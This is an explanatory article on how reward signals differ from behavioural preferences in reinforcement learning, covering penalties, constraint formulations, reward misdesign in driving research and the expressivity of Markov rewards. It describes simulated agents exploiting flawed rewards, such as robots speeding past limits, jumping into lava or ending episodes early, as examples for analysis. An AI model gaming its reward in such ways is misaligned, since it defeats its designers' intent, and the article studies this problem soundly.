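# Behavioural Preferences and Reward Signals in Reinforcement Learning

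## What is the difference between a reward and a behavioural preference?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts itself to increase the total. Engineers use this method to train walking robots, game characters and power-grid controllers. They usually also want the agent to meet other requirements, called behavioural preferences. For example, a robot should stay under a speed limit, and a grid controller should keep every power line below its rated load. An agent can collect a great deal of reward while violating these preferences.

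### Reward, policy and return

Suppose a team trains a simulated robot to run. The team gives it one point for each metre it covers and also requires it to stay under 2 metres per second. Every tenth of a second in the simulation, the agent reads the *state*, a list of numbers describing the robot's joints and their velocities, and picks an *action*, a set of torques to apply. *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (Marzari, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a standard simulated runner, HalfCheetah, whose state has 18 numbers and whose action has 6.

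The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns a state into an action or a probability for each possible action. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, here 1,000 steps. The *reward* is the number given at each step, here the metres covered during that tenth of a second. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode.

Most training methods shrink later rewards before adding them. They multiply the reward at step *t* by γ to the power *t*, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a point earned 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point earned immediately. Starting positions vary and policies often choose partly at random, so no two episodes need give the same return, and training aims at the average. For a policy π, the expected return is

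$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where *R*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, *T* is the last step, and 𝔼 stands for the average over the episodes that the policy produces.

A jog at 1.9 metres per second earns a reward of 0.19 per step, or 190 over the episode without discounting. A sprint at 3 metres per second earns 300 over the episode. Training that works well will produce the sprint. The speed limit is not in *J*, so it does not affect the outcome.

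### Preference and cost

A behavioural preference is a condition that designers want an agent's behaviour to meet while it does its task. The agent needs to do both, because a robot could obey a speed limit by standing still and never do its task.

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, apply the term "behavioural preference" to characters in video games. Their agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off forbidden terrain 99% of the time and having energy left 99% of the time. A game character that looks the wrong way harms nobody, so the idea is broader than safety. Marzari and colleagues apply the term to safety matters, namely speed limits, overloads in a power network, and collisions. In much of the remaining literature, the same formal object is called a "safety constraint".

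To train or test against a preference, designers need a signal that records each breach. This signal is the *cost*, a second number given at every step alongside the reward. In the speed-limited running tasks studied in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026), the cost is 1 when the robot exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise. Its sum over an episode is the number of steps spent speeding, which is 0 for the jog and 1,000 for the sprint. Dividing that sum by the length of the episode gives the share of time in breach, so a designer can ask the robot to keep to the limit "99% of the time". One limitation is that this cost treats 2.1 metres per second and 4 metres per second alike.

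(The word can confuse readers who come from control engineering, where "cost" often means the task objective itself, with the sign turned round so that smaller is better. Researchers on constrained reinforcement learning reserve it for breaches.)

Reward and cost often conflict, though they don't have to. In one task from *PowerZooJax* (2026), a set of simulated power systems for testing learned controllers, the reward is the negative of the power lost in the wires. The cost is the number of points in the network where the voltage is outside the permitted range. Reducing losses often pushes voltages towards the edge of that range, so an agent that earns more reward often moves closer to incurring cost.

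"Preference" has another meaning in work on language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two outputs and pick the better one, and developers typically train a model on those choices to supply the reward. A preference in this sense is data about a person's choice, used to produce the reward, whereas a behavioural preference is a condition on conduct that designers write down and may or may not include in the reward. One system can involve both, as in Safe RLHF, a method cited by Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that seeks to limit harmful text while keeping the model helpful.

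### How reward training misses a preference

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) helps explain the difference between a reward and a behavioural preference through a set of small, board-like games built at DeepMind. Each game gives the agent a reward and also has a performance score, hidden from the agent, that captures what the designers want. The paper calls it a specification problem when the reward and the score differ, and a robustness problem when they match but the agent still does badly.

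The most obvious failure is a reward that omits something the designer cares about. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room may break a vase on the way, because the vase doesn't affect its return. One of the games by Leike and colleagues has the same structure. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step, and a box stands on the short route. The hidden score subtracts another 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner, where the agent cannot push it back. Leike and colleagues trained two learning algorithms on their games. Both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but they did poorly on the hidden scores in the games where the two differ, because they had no information about the difference.

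Designers can include a preference in the reward and still not get the behaviour they want if another behaviour earns more. In the speed limit example, with a penalty of 0.05 for every step over the limit, sprinting still earns 0.25 per step, compared with 0.19 for jogging. Sometimes designers don't anticipate the behaviour that earns more. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) warns that an agent facing a penalty at every step may learn to crash the grid early, since a short episode collects fewer penalties than a long one. The paper does not report observing such a crash, but the reasoning is sound. At a penalty of 1 per step, an agent that fails at step 10 loses 10 points, while one that survives to step 1,000 loses 1,000. Roy and colleagues describe the opposite problem, in which a bonus at every step gives the agent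 a reason to delay finishing.

Finally, the reward can be right and the learning can fall short. Roy and colleagues note that current deep learning methods carry no guarantee of finding the best policy, so even a correctly written reward may not produce the behaviour it describes. Marzari and colleagues give a concrete mechanism: a robot loses points for collisions, but its training episodes start at random places all over the map, so it meets any one awkward corner too seldom to learn how to handle it. (The robustness problems of Leike and colleagues cover this and rather more, including agents that learn on one map and then face a slightly different one.)

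To tell a faulty reward from faulty learning, one can compare the returns, under the reward as written, of a policy that obeys the preference and a policy that breaks it. If the policy that breaks the preference earns more, the reward is faulty, and better training will only make the agent break the preference more reliably. If the obedient policy earns more but the agent still breaks the preference, the problem is in the training. This check requires an obedient policy, which is trivial to find for a jogging robot but may be the whole difficulty for a power grid.

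### On average, with high probability, always

"Stay under the speed limit" is still ambiguous, because it leaves open how often an exception is tolerable. Write *c* for the cost at each step, 1 for a breach and 0 otherwise. The weakest common reading limits the average total per episode to some budget *d*:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}c_t\right]\le d$$

A stronger reading asks that an episode contain no breach at all with high probability, where δ is the tolerated share of episodes that do contain one:

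$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\left(c_t=0\ \text{for every } t\right)\ge 1-\delta$$

The strongest constraint allows no breach at any step of any episode, so the probability of satisfying it must be 1. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) use three similar levels for robot safety in *Safe Learning in Robotics*: encouraged, satisfied with a set probability, and guaranteed. They place limits on average cost at the lowest level, together with simple penalties.

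The average limit deserves that low placing. Tetteh and Fleming give a small example with a budget of 25. A policy runs for 100 episodes, with a cost of 0 in 90 of them and 100 in the other 10. Its average cost is 10, well within the budget, although one episode in ten has four times the permitted cost. For the running robot, this means 100 steps of speeding in each of those ten episodes. The policy fails any requirement that 95% of episodes be free of breaches, and so also fails the stricter requirement that all of them be. The average limit permits even worse episodes. With 1,000 steps to an episode, the robot could speed at every step of one episode in forty, and the average would still be exactly 25.

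Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SteinGate*, object to average limits because a policy can offset rare catastrophes with a large number of safe runs. Tetteh and Fleming observed this when they tested five standard algorithms on a task in which a simulated robot must reach goals among hazards. One of them, constrained policy optimization, averaged a cost of 19 against the budget of 25, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. It also performed the task poorly, with a return of 2.9, while three of the other algorithms had returns of about 25 but exceeded even the average limit. These figures come from three training runs with 100 test episodes each, so the exact size of the tail is uncertain, but the gap between 19 and 139 is wide enough to leave plenty of room for error. On speed-limited running tasks in the same paper, several methods kept the worst tenth within budget too,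 so an average limit allows bad episodes but doesn't make them inevitable.

The probabilistic version can set the probability per step, as Brunke and colleagues do, or per episode, as in the formula above, and the two should not be confused. If a robot stays under the limit with probability 99.9% at each step, and breaches are independent, only about 37% of 1,000-step episodes have no breach. Real breaches often come in clusters, which would raise that figure.

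Average limits and probability limits are connected in one direction. Wachi and colleagues use the fact that the probability of at least one breach cannot exceed the expected number of breaches. If the average is at most 0.05 breaches per episode, at most 5% of episodes can contain a breach. With a budget of 25, the inequality is uninformative because a probability can never exceed 1. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) likewise show that a suitable cost can make an average limit imply a probability limit, and they stress that the two are not equivalent.

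Many researchers still use the average, largely because it is convenient. Expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected return, so methods built for one extend easily to the other, while Wachi and colleagues describe the whole-episode probability as hard to handle directly. Mestres and colleagues do train against such a probability, and they ran the resulting policies on a humanoid robot and a small drone. However, their theory bounds the violation only up to estimation error, and they acknowledge that the practical version does not meet all of the theory's assumptions.

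The word "always" needs the most careful reading. One version that Wachi and colleagues list requires the total cost to stay within budget in every episode, so a budget of 25 still allows 25 steps of speeding per episode. Another forbids a breach at any step. Designers must also say whether the guarantee covers training, when the agent is still learning what its actions do, or only the finished policy. Brunke and colleagues point out that any such guarantee depends on the assumptions built into the description of the problem. For the running robot, those would include how much a given torque can accelerate it before the next step and how accurately it measures its own speed.

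## Why does a rewarded agent break a speed limit, and does a penalty stop it?

An agent trained to run breaks a speed limit because speeding earns more reward. A penalty stops the agent only if it exceeds that gain, and designers have trouble setting a penalty high enough to do this without harming the agent's performance on the rest of the task.

### Two running robots

Much of the evidence comes from two simulated robots in *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a public test suite. HalfCheetah is the six-jointed runner described earlier, and Hopper is a single leg with three joints that moves by jumping. Both earn reward for the distance they move forward at each step and lose reward for moving backward. The speed limit is 3.2096 metres per second for HalfCheetah and 0.7402 for Hopper, and every step above it has a cost of 1.

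*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) explains that each of these limits is half the top speed the robot reaches after ten million steps of training without a limit. That training uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that changes the policy a little at a time. Doubling the limits gives unconstrained top speeds of about 6.42 metres per second for HalfCheetah and 1.48 for Hopper.

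So the limits reflect what the robots can do, not the speed at which one might fall or hurt somebody. An agent that obeys them gives up roughly half the reward it could earn from running. Because the benchmark's designers built in this conflict between reward and preference, results on these tasks show what happens when the two conflict, but not how often they do in practice.

The tasks are otherwise easy. *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (2023) describes them as less challenging than other tests because they have no obstacles or random elements. Every algorithm it tested on them learned well. Researchers still use them: *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) includes both robots in its experiments.

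### What a fixed penalty deters

Suppose the reward at each step equals the robot's speed *v* in metres per second, and each step above the limit *L* costs a fixed penalty *p*. A robot running exactly at the limit earns *L* per step. A speeding robot earns *v* − *p*. Speeding therefore pays whenever

$$v > L + p$$

Marzari and colleagues chose a penalty of 0.1 from 0, 0.1 and 0.25. In HalfCheetah, where the limit is 3.21 metres per second, this penalty makes speeds between 3.21 and 3.31 score lower than running at the limit, but every higher speed still scores more. At 6.42 metres per second, the agent loses 100 points in penalties over 1,000 steps and still collects about 6,320, compared with 3,210 at the limit.

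| Penalty per step | HalfCheetah speeds that no longer pay (m/s) | Hopper speeds that no longer pay (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.21 to 3.31 | 0.74 to 0.84 |
| 0.25 | 3.21 to 3.46 | 0.74 to 0.99 |
| 1 | 3.21 to 4.21 | all it can reach |
| 3.21 | all it can reach | all it can reach |

Because the limit is half the top speed, the smallest penalty that cancels the extra reward from speeding is equal to the limit itself. A designer can find this penalty only by first training an agent without a limit to see how fast it goes. If a better algorithm later got HalfCheetah to 10 metres per second, a penalty of 3.21 would no longer be enough.

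Another weakness of a fixed penalty is that it is the same at 3.3 metres per second as at 6. Once the agent is over the limit, going faster earns more reward and no further penalty. If the penalty is too small, the best policy is therefore still to sprint at full speed rather than to run slightly too fast.

A penalty that grows with the excess speed would avoid this. If the designer subtracts *k*(*v* − *L*) at every step above the limit, with *k* greater than 1, each extra metre per second adds more penalty than reward, so running at the limit becomes the best policy whatever the agent's top speed. *V-OCBF* (2025) already replaces the 0-or-1 violation signal in these tasks with the margin *L* − *v*, though it does so to learn a safety filter. To set *k*, the designer must know how much reward the agent gains by going further past the limit, which is obvious when the reward is speed but much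 less so when it is a power company's losses or a won game.

This arithmetic is approximate. *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* notes that a high score in the velocity tasks depends on more than speed. Marzari and colleagues call the reward "directly proportional" to speed, and a different constant of proportionality would change the answer. If the reward were the distance in metres covered per step, HalfCheetah's steps of 0.05 seconds would mean that a penalty of 0.1 cancelled the reward from an extra 2 metres per second, so the agent would gain from speeding only above 5.21 metres per second. For Hopper, with steps of 0.008 seconds, the same penalty would outweigh the gain from any reachable speed above the limit.

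### When a higher return means worse behaviour

Marzari and colleagues trained agents with PPO and a related algorithm, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), 50 times each. They also trained versions with their own method, ε-retrain, which restarts some episodes near states where the agent broke the preference. All the agents faced the same penalty. On both robots, plain PPO and TRPO earned substantially higher returns than the ε-retrain versions but had notably higher costs.

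On most benchmarks the higher return would settle which method is better. Here the extra return consists largely of the speeding itself, so a reader who looks only at the return would pick the wrong agents, and Marzari and colleagues warn that the result is easy to misunderstand. (It also suggests that the reward is close to speed in metres per second. If it were raw distance, the faster Hopper agents should have earned less than the slower ones.)

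If speeding still earns a higher return after the penalty, the slower agents complied by falling short of the highest return available to them. Their reward would then still be faulty by the earlier test, which compares the return of an obedient policy with that of a disobedient one. Longer training or a stronger algorithm could in principle bring the speeding back.

In another task from the same experiments, a wheeled robot must reach goals without hitting obstacles. Collisions break the preference and also slow the robot down, so return is a fair guide to how well it behaves. PPO with ε-retrain had both fewer collisions and a higher return than plain PPO. When breaking the preference helps with the task, a higher return can instead accompany worse behaviour.

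Algorithms built to respect a limit can show the same pattern. In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), two such algorithms, FOCOPS and PCPO, earned more reward than the paper's own method on HalfCheetah and the four-legged robot Ant, but struggled to find a policy that stayed within the limit of 25 speeding steps per episode. Two penalty-based algorithms had the opposite problem and earned less reward than they could have, which the paper attributes to how sharply the training signal changes near the limit.

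### Searching for the right weights

A designer who finds a penalty too small can raise it and train again. With one requirement this is tedious but usually works. Roy and colleagues measured how it goes with two and three, using their game character that must reach a goal while watching a marker, staying off lava and keeping some energy in reserve. They subtracted a separate penalty for each breach:

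$$R'(s,a)=R(s,a)-w_{1}\mathbf{1}_{\text{not looking}}-w_{2}\mathbf{1}_{\text{in lava}}-w_{3}\mathbf{1}_{\text{no energy}}$$

Each symbol **1** equals 1 when the character is breaking the corresponding rule and 0 otherwise, and the weights *w* set the size of the penalties. Roy and colleagues tried seven values for each weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. They trained an agent on each combination of weights for three million steps and tested it on 1,000 episodes.

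When the only requirement was to watch the marker, the search took seven runs. All seven agents met the requirement, and many of them also navigated well. Adding a requirement about lava raised the number of runs to 49, of which two produced an agent that met both requirements and performed well. With all three requirements, the search took 343 runs, or about a billion steps of simulation, and produced no agent that met all three and performed well.

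Almost any penalty weight works for watching a marker, because doing so hardly interferes with walking to a goal. The weight matters more for lava, which lies in the way. Suppose the goal is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, as in this game. Arriving in 5 steps is then worth 0.59, and arriving in 10 is worth 0.35. With a weight of 0.1, a shortcut through two squares of lava gains the agent 0.24 for a penalty of at most 0.2, so the agent takes it. With a weight of 10, a route with a one-in-ten chance of a single step in lava has an expected penalty of 1, which cancels the value of the goal. An agent can then do better by staying on safe ground and never heading for the goal. The designers' requirement allows lava 1% of the time, so they would have tolerated the route with the small risk of lava.

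The weights also depend on each other, so a designer can't settle one before tuning the next. The two successful pairs were 0.10 with 2.0 and 0.25 with 1.0. The search also covered 0.10 with 1.0 and 0.25 with 2.0, and neither worked.

Some of the failure may come from the search itself, which tried only seven values per weight and trained one agent per combination, so luck plays a part. A good policy does exist, because Roy and colleagues later met five requirements at once in the same game with a method that adjusts the weights during training. But those agents trained for ten million steps, and the ones in the search for only three million. Even with longer training, the number of combinations would still grow with each added requirement, and the same kind of search over five requirements would take 16,807 runs.

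### When ending the episode pays

The earlier examples of a crashed grid and a delayed finish depend on episodes that can end at different times. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox points out that adding a constant to the reward at every step does not change the best policy when every episode has the same length, but can change it in tasks that end at a goal or a failure.

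*Tiered Reward* (Zhou, Sundara Raman and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent crossing a small grid towards a goal. Some squares contain lava, which ends the episode. The reward is 0 at the goal, −0.9 on an ordinary square and −1 in lava, so the three are ranked correctly. The discount factor is 0.9. Suppose the agent is next to the lava and three moves from the goal. Walking to the goal takes it over two more ordinary squares, for a total reward of −0.9 − 0.81 = −1.71. Stepping into the lava gives −1, so the agent earns more by doing that, ignoring any chance of slipping.

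A bonus can do the reverse. In one of Knox's examples, the agent earns 1 for each move towards the goal and 0 for any other move. By stepping forward and back repeatedly, it can earn more than it would by reaching the goal. Designers often add such a bonus to guide the agent.

For power grids, *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* avoids the early exit with a reward that is never strongly negative. An invalid action earns 0. Otherwise the reward is

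$$R=\frac{\text{MaxLoss}-\text{Loss}}{\text{MaxLoss}}$$

where MaxLoss is the price of electricity times all the power generated, and Loss is the same price times the generated power that does not reach consumers. The price cancels out, and the reward is simply the power delivered divided by the power generated.

If 2% of the power is lost in transmission, the agent earns 0.98 per step. Over a full scenario of 2,016 five-minute steps, it earns about 1,976. Crashing the grid early now earns the agent much less, because a blackout after ten steps leaves it with less than 10.

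The drawback of this safety is a weak signal about everything else. Cutting losses from 2% to 1% earns an extra 0.01 per step, or about 20 points over the week, and the agent could earn as much by keeping the grid up for about 20 more steps. The formula does not include line loading, so an overloaded line lowers the return only indirectly, through extra losses or a later blackout. A preference against overloads would need some other means of enforcement.

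### Published rewards for self-driving cars

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined reward functions from published research on driving rather than toy problems. The team collected 19 papers, mostly from leading robotics and machine learning conferences and journals, and studied 10 in full, usually with help from the papers' authors. They applied eight checks for common errors in reward design. The two described next can be applied to the reward function itself, without training an agent.

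One check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. People agree that the crash is worse, so it should have the lower return. Of the nine published reward functions that allowed this comparison, seven gave the crash the higher return.

Knox shows how easily a collision penalty can be too small. If a car gains 1 point for each stretch of progress and loses 1 for a collision, it has 3 points after four good stretches and a crash, while a parked car has 0. Some published penalties were larger but had the same flaw. One reward function gives up to 1 point per step for driving at 80 kilometres per hour and subtracts 10 for a collision, so eleven steps at that speed outweigh a crash. Another subtracts 50 points for a collision and also 50 for running out of time, so a car that is going to be late anyway has little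 reason to avoid crashing.

Ranking the outcomes correctly is still not enough, because a driving policy produces a mixture of them. Take returns of 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A policy that arrives nine times in ten and crashes once has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which beats staying parked. Few people would get into that car. Knox and colleagues therefore look for the arrival probability *p* at which driving and staying parked have equal value:

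$$p\,G(\text{arrive})+(1-p)\,G(\text{crash})=G(\text{parked})$$

where *G* is the return of each drive. In this example *p* is 0.83, so the reward favours driving even if the car crashes in almost one trip in six. Knox and colleagues convert such figures into kilometres per collision and compare them with the records of American drivers, including drunk teenagers.

The designer would have to set the crash reward to about −1,000,000 to move the break-even point to one crash in 100,000 trips. Training software often clips rewards to a narrow range to keep learning stable. Clipping to between −1 and 1 would change the crash reward to −1 and the arrival reward to 1, so any car that arrives more than half the time would score higher on average than a parked one.

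How a reward ranks crashes matters when safe arrival is uncertain, as it always is on a road. Under these papers' rewards, an agent able to arrive safely every time would still earn the most by doing so, and Knox and colleagues did not show that any trained car crashed on purpose. Most of the published rewards, and in some cases all of them, failed the first three checks.

Thirteen of the 19 papers also rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane. One penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Knox and colleagues advise designers to reward outcomes and leave the means to the agent. Behavioural preferences are by definition conditions on conduct, but they are compatible with this advice when the conduct matters in itself. Knox and colleagues count obeying the law among the things that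 make a drive good, so on their account the reward should include a legal speed limit but not a preference for the middle of the lane.

Designers mostly choose such rewards by training an agent and changing the numbers if they dislike the result. Knox reports that all eight research groups that described their process did this, as did 92% of 24 reinforcement-learning practitioners in a survey. He also found that a reward that works best with one training set-up can do worse with another, so the two good pairs of weights that Roy and colleagues found might not work well with a different algorithm.

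Progress since then looks slow. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards apart from these manual checks. It considers some of the checks impractical to do by hand for a task as complicated as driving, and suggests using software that generates critical traffic scenarios as a first step toward automating them.

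### Can careful design work?

Zhou and colleagues show that it can, for one class of tasks. They divide an agent's possible situations into obstacles, goals and background (everything else). Reaching a goal or an obstacle ends the episode. One policy *dominates* another if, by every point in time, it is at least as likely to have reached a goal and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, and at some point it is strictly better on at least one of the two. A good reward should never lead to a dominated policy, because another policy would be clearly better.

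Putting the three rewards in the right order does not achieve this. Zhou and colleagues drew 1,000 random rewards for the small lava grid, all with lava below background and background below goal. For 90.5% of them, the policy with the highest return was a dominated one. Their remedy, Tiered Reward, adds a condition on the sizes:

$$r_{\text{obstacle}}<\frac{r_{\text{background}}}{1-\gamma}<r_{\text{goal}}$$

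Hitting an obstacle must give a lower return than wandering in the background forever, and reaching a goal must give a higher one. The reward that made the agent jump into lava fails this test because wandering forever returns −0.9 / 0.1 = −9, while lava gives only −1. Setting the lava reward to −10 would fix this.

Under this condition, delaying the goal by one step always lowers the return, and delaying an obstacle by one step always raises it. A policy that dominates another reaches goals sooner or more often and obstacles later or less often, so it must earn a higher return. The policy with the highest return therefore can't be dominated. The proof doesn't depend on how the environment responds to actions, so a designer can apply the rule without knowing this. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Another reward for the grid, with lava at −1, background at −0.1 and the goal at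 1, lies exactly on the boundary and still produces a good policy.

A version with more tiers allows intermediate stages and doesn't require bad states to end the episode. However, all rewards must be zero or negative, and each tier below the goal must be worse than the next one up by more than a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at a discount factor of 0.99. The range of rewards therefore grows quickly as tiers are added. When Zhou and colleagues scaled their rewards to between −1 and 0 for neural-network training, the values in the upper tiers shrank to between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁵. In one of their three test environments, using more than five tiers slowed learning.

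A speed limit can fit the simple version if the designer changes the task so that the robot's goal is a finish line, the run ends at the first step over the limit, and every legal speed earns the same small negative reward. The robot would then have reason to hurry but stay within the limit, and the guarantee would hold for a policy that truly maximises the return.

However, the guarantee does not determine how much speeding to accept. A policy that finishes sooner but breaks the limit more often and a slower, more careful policy may both be undominated, and Zhou and colleagues deliberately treat such policies as incomparable. Their inequality cannot express a requirement such as "over the limit in at most 1% of runs", so a designer who needs one has to go back to adjusting the rewards and retraining.

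## Can every preference be expressed as a reward?

Some preferences cannot be expressed as a reward. A designer can express an outright ban as a penalty if the problem is finite and some policy never breaks the ban. But if a rule allows something a quarter of the time, or requires the agent to be consistent, there may be no reward that expresses it unless the agent has a memory.

### The reward hypothesis and a reply

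In 2004 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that people can treat everything they mean by goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. If he is right, a designer could express every behavioural preference in the reward, and a separate cost signal would be convenient but unnecessary.

*Reward is enough* (Silver et al., 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, makes a different and bolder claim, that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence, including perception, language and social skill. It cites AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of 1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 before the end, and discovered new openings without being rewarded for them. However, the rules of Go already reduce the goal to one number, so AlphaZero's success is no evidence that a speed limit could be reduced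 to one too.

Silver and colleagues mostly assert their claims about what rewards can express, rather than argue for them. They write that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk, and that for any behaviour, some reward can in principle encode it. The second claim is true for a single, fully specified policy, because the designer can give a reward of 1 whenever the agent does what that policy would do and 0 otherwise. However, the designer must then know the right policy in advance.

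In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that a weighted sum can't select every compromise between objectives. Suppose a delivery robot has three speeds. Fast has a reward of 1 and a penalty of 1, medium has a reward of 0.2 and a penalty of 0.25, and slow has neither. With a penalty weight *w*, their weighted sums are 1 − *w*, 0.2 − 0.25*w* and 0. Medium beats slow only if *w* is below 0.8 and beats fast only if *w* is above about 1.07, so no weight selects medium.

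This is a limit on weighted sums of two given signals. The example doesn't refute the reward hypothesis, because the designer could still get medium speed by rewarding it directly. Vamplew and colleagues also point to *lexicographic* orderings, which rank policies by one objective and use a second only to break ties, as in "safety first, then speed". In general, no single number can represent such an ordering. They recommend giving the agent a list of separate rewards, which would also let it adapt quickly when people change their minds about the trade-off.

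### When a large enough penalty works

"Safety first" is less of a problem when the numbers of states and actions are finite. The agent maximises *J*(π) − *wC*(π), where *J*(π) is a policy's expected return and *C*(π) is its expected total cost, discounted in the same way. Suppose at least one policy never breaks the limit. Let *J*<sub>safe</sub> be the highest return among such policies and *J*<sub>max</sub> the highest return of any policy.

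A *deterministic* policy always takes the same action in the same state. With 10 states and 3 actions there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 of them. Because the number is finite, one of the policies that sometimes break the limit must have the smallest expected cost. Call this cost *C*<sub>min</sub>. It is above zero, and every deterministic policy that breaks the limit scores at most *J*<sub>max</sub> − *wC*<sub>min</sub>. The best obedient policy pays no penalty and scores *J*<sub>safe</sub>. Breaking the limit therefore never pays if

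$$w>\frac{J_{\max}-J_{\text{safe}}}{C_{\min}}$$

The same is true of policies that choose partly at random. The score of such a policy is a weighted average of the scores of deterministic policies. If the policy ever breaks the limit, the average includes at least one score below *J*<sub>safe</sub> and none above it, so every optimal policy stays within the limit.

The required penalty can be very large. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, so returns lie between 0 and 100. Suppose the most careful disobedient policy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a single breach on the first step, so *C*<sub>min</sub> is 0.001. If the possible gain in return is 100, the penalty must exceed 100,000 under the formula.

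The formula can overestimate the required penalty, because the largest gain and the smallest cost may belong to different policies. The exact threshold is the largest ratio of gain to cost for any one policy. For HalfCheetah, this threshold is the penalty of 3.21 derived earlier.

The argument also requires a policy that is certain to stay within the limit. No such policy exists if a gust of wind can push the robot over the limit whatever it does. With continuous actions, there may also be no smallest positive breach probability, since policies can have probabilities of 0.001, 0.0001 and so on. A finite penalty still works if the gain from breaking the limit shrinks at least as fast as the breach probability, but no finite penalty is large enough if the gain shrinks more slowly.

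In *Reward Bound for Behavioral Guarantee of Model-Based Planning Agents*, An, Ding and Du (2024) derive a similar bound for the reward at a goal. Their agent plans ahead in a deterministic environment with no negative rewards. It is certain to reach the goal in time if the goal's reward, discounted as though the agent arrived at the last permitted step, exceeds the total reward on any path that misses the goal. For example, if the agent plans 20 steps ahead, the discount factor is 0.99 and other states give a reward of at most 1, a goal reward of 25 is enough. An and colleagues observe that practitioners often set the goal reward to an arbitrary number such as 9999 instead, and that the agent may then head for another state with a similarly large reward.

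Very large penalties also make learning harder. With the penalty of 100,000, a policy with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a breach per episode has an expected penalty of 100 per episode. In a batch of 1,000 episodes, there is a 37% chance that no breach occurs and the policy looks harmless, while a batch with two breaches makes it look twice as bad as it is. Estimating the expected penalty to within about 10 takes around 100,000 episodes. Rescaling would also shrink the smaller rewards, here from 1 to 0.00001, as with Tiered Reward. The agent may also learn to avoid the task altogether, as in the lava game.

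### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

A penalty on a forbidden action is a *Markov reward*, meaning that it depends only on the agent's current state, the action and perhaps the next state, not on how the agent reached the current state. This is the standard kind of reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies which tasks it can express.

"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" considers three ways for a designer to state a task. The designer can list the acceptable policies, rank policies from better to worse, or rank *trajectories*, which are fixed-length sequences of states and actions. Either ranking may leave some items uncompared. A ranking of trajectories could capture a request such as "safely reach the goal in under thirty steps, or at least the halfway point in under twenty".

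A reward captures a list of acceptable policies if each of them has a higher expected return from the start state than every policy not on the list. A stricter version also requires the acceptable policies to have the same expected return. Abel and colleagues proved that each of the three kinds of task includes cases that no Markov reward captures.

One such case needs only two states. Imagine a warehouse robot that patrols a loop with two corridors and meets a person in each. It may pass everyone on the left or everyone on the right, but it must not mix the two, because people need to know what to expect. Its state tells it which corridor it is in and nothing about what it did in the last one. Let *l*₁ and *r*₁ be the rewards for passing on the left and right in the first corridor, and *l*₂ and *r*₂ those in the second. One lap then earns:

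| Policy | Acceptable? | Discounted reward per lap |
|---|---|---|
| left, left | yes | *l*₁ + γ*l*₂ |
| right, right | yes | *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ |
| left, right | no | *l*₁ + γ*r*₂ |
| right, left | no | *r*₁ + γ*l*₂ |

The two acceptable rows add up to the same total as the two unacceptable ones. Later laps repeat the same sums with smaller weights, so the totals stay equal. The acceptable policies therefore can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones, whatever the four rewards and the discount factor are. If "always left" and "always right" are both optimal, the policies that mix left and right are optimal too.

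Other preferences about the same robot are easy to express. To ban passing on the right in the second corridor, the designer only needs to penalise it. "Anything except right both times" can be expressed by giving a reward of 1 for left and 0 for right, as long as the acceptable policies need not earn equal total rewards. The consistency rule can't be expressed because the acceptable side in one corridor depends on the side chosen in the other. The proof also relies on both acceptable policies visiting the same two corridors. If they led to different places, a mixture of the two might take the robot somewhere that neither visits, and the designer could put a low reward there.

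To see how common such failures are, Abel and colleagues drew random lists of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some lists had no reward that captured them. The share of lists that a reward could capture fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The failures therefore also occur outside hand-picked examples, but random lists are weak evidence of how often a reward would fail to capture an engineer's real preference.

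The same paper gives a method that finds a suitable reward whenever one exists and otherwise shows that none does. A policy's return is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by how often the policy collects it, with later visits discounted. The requirement that one policy have a higher return than another is therefore a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and linear programming, a standard technique, can solve a set of these inequalities together.

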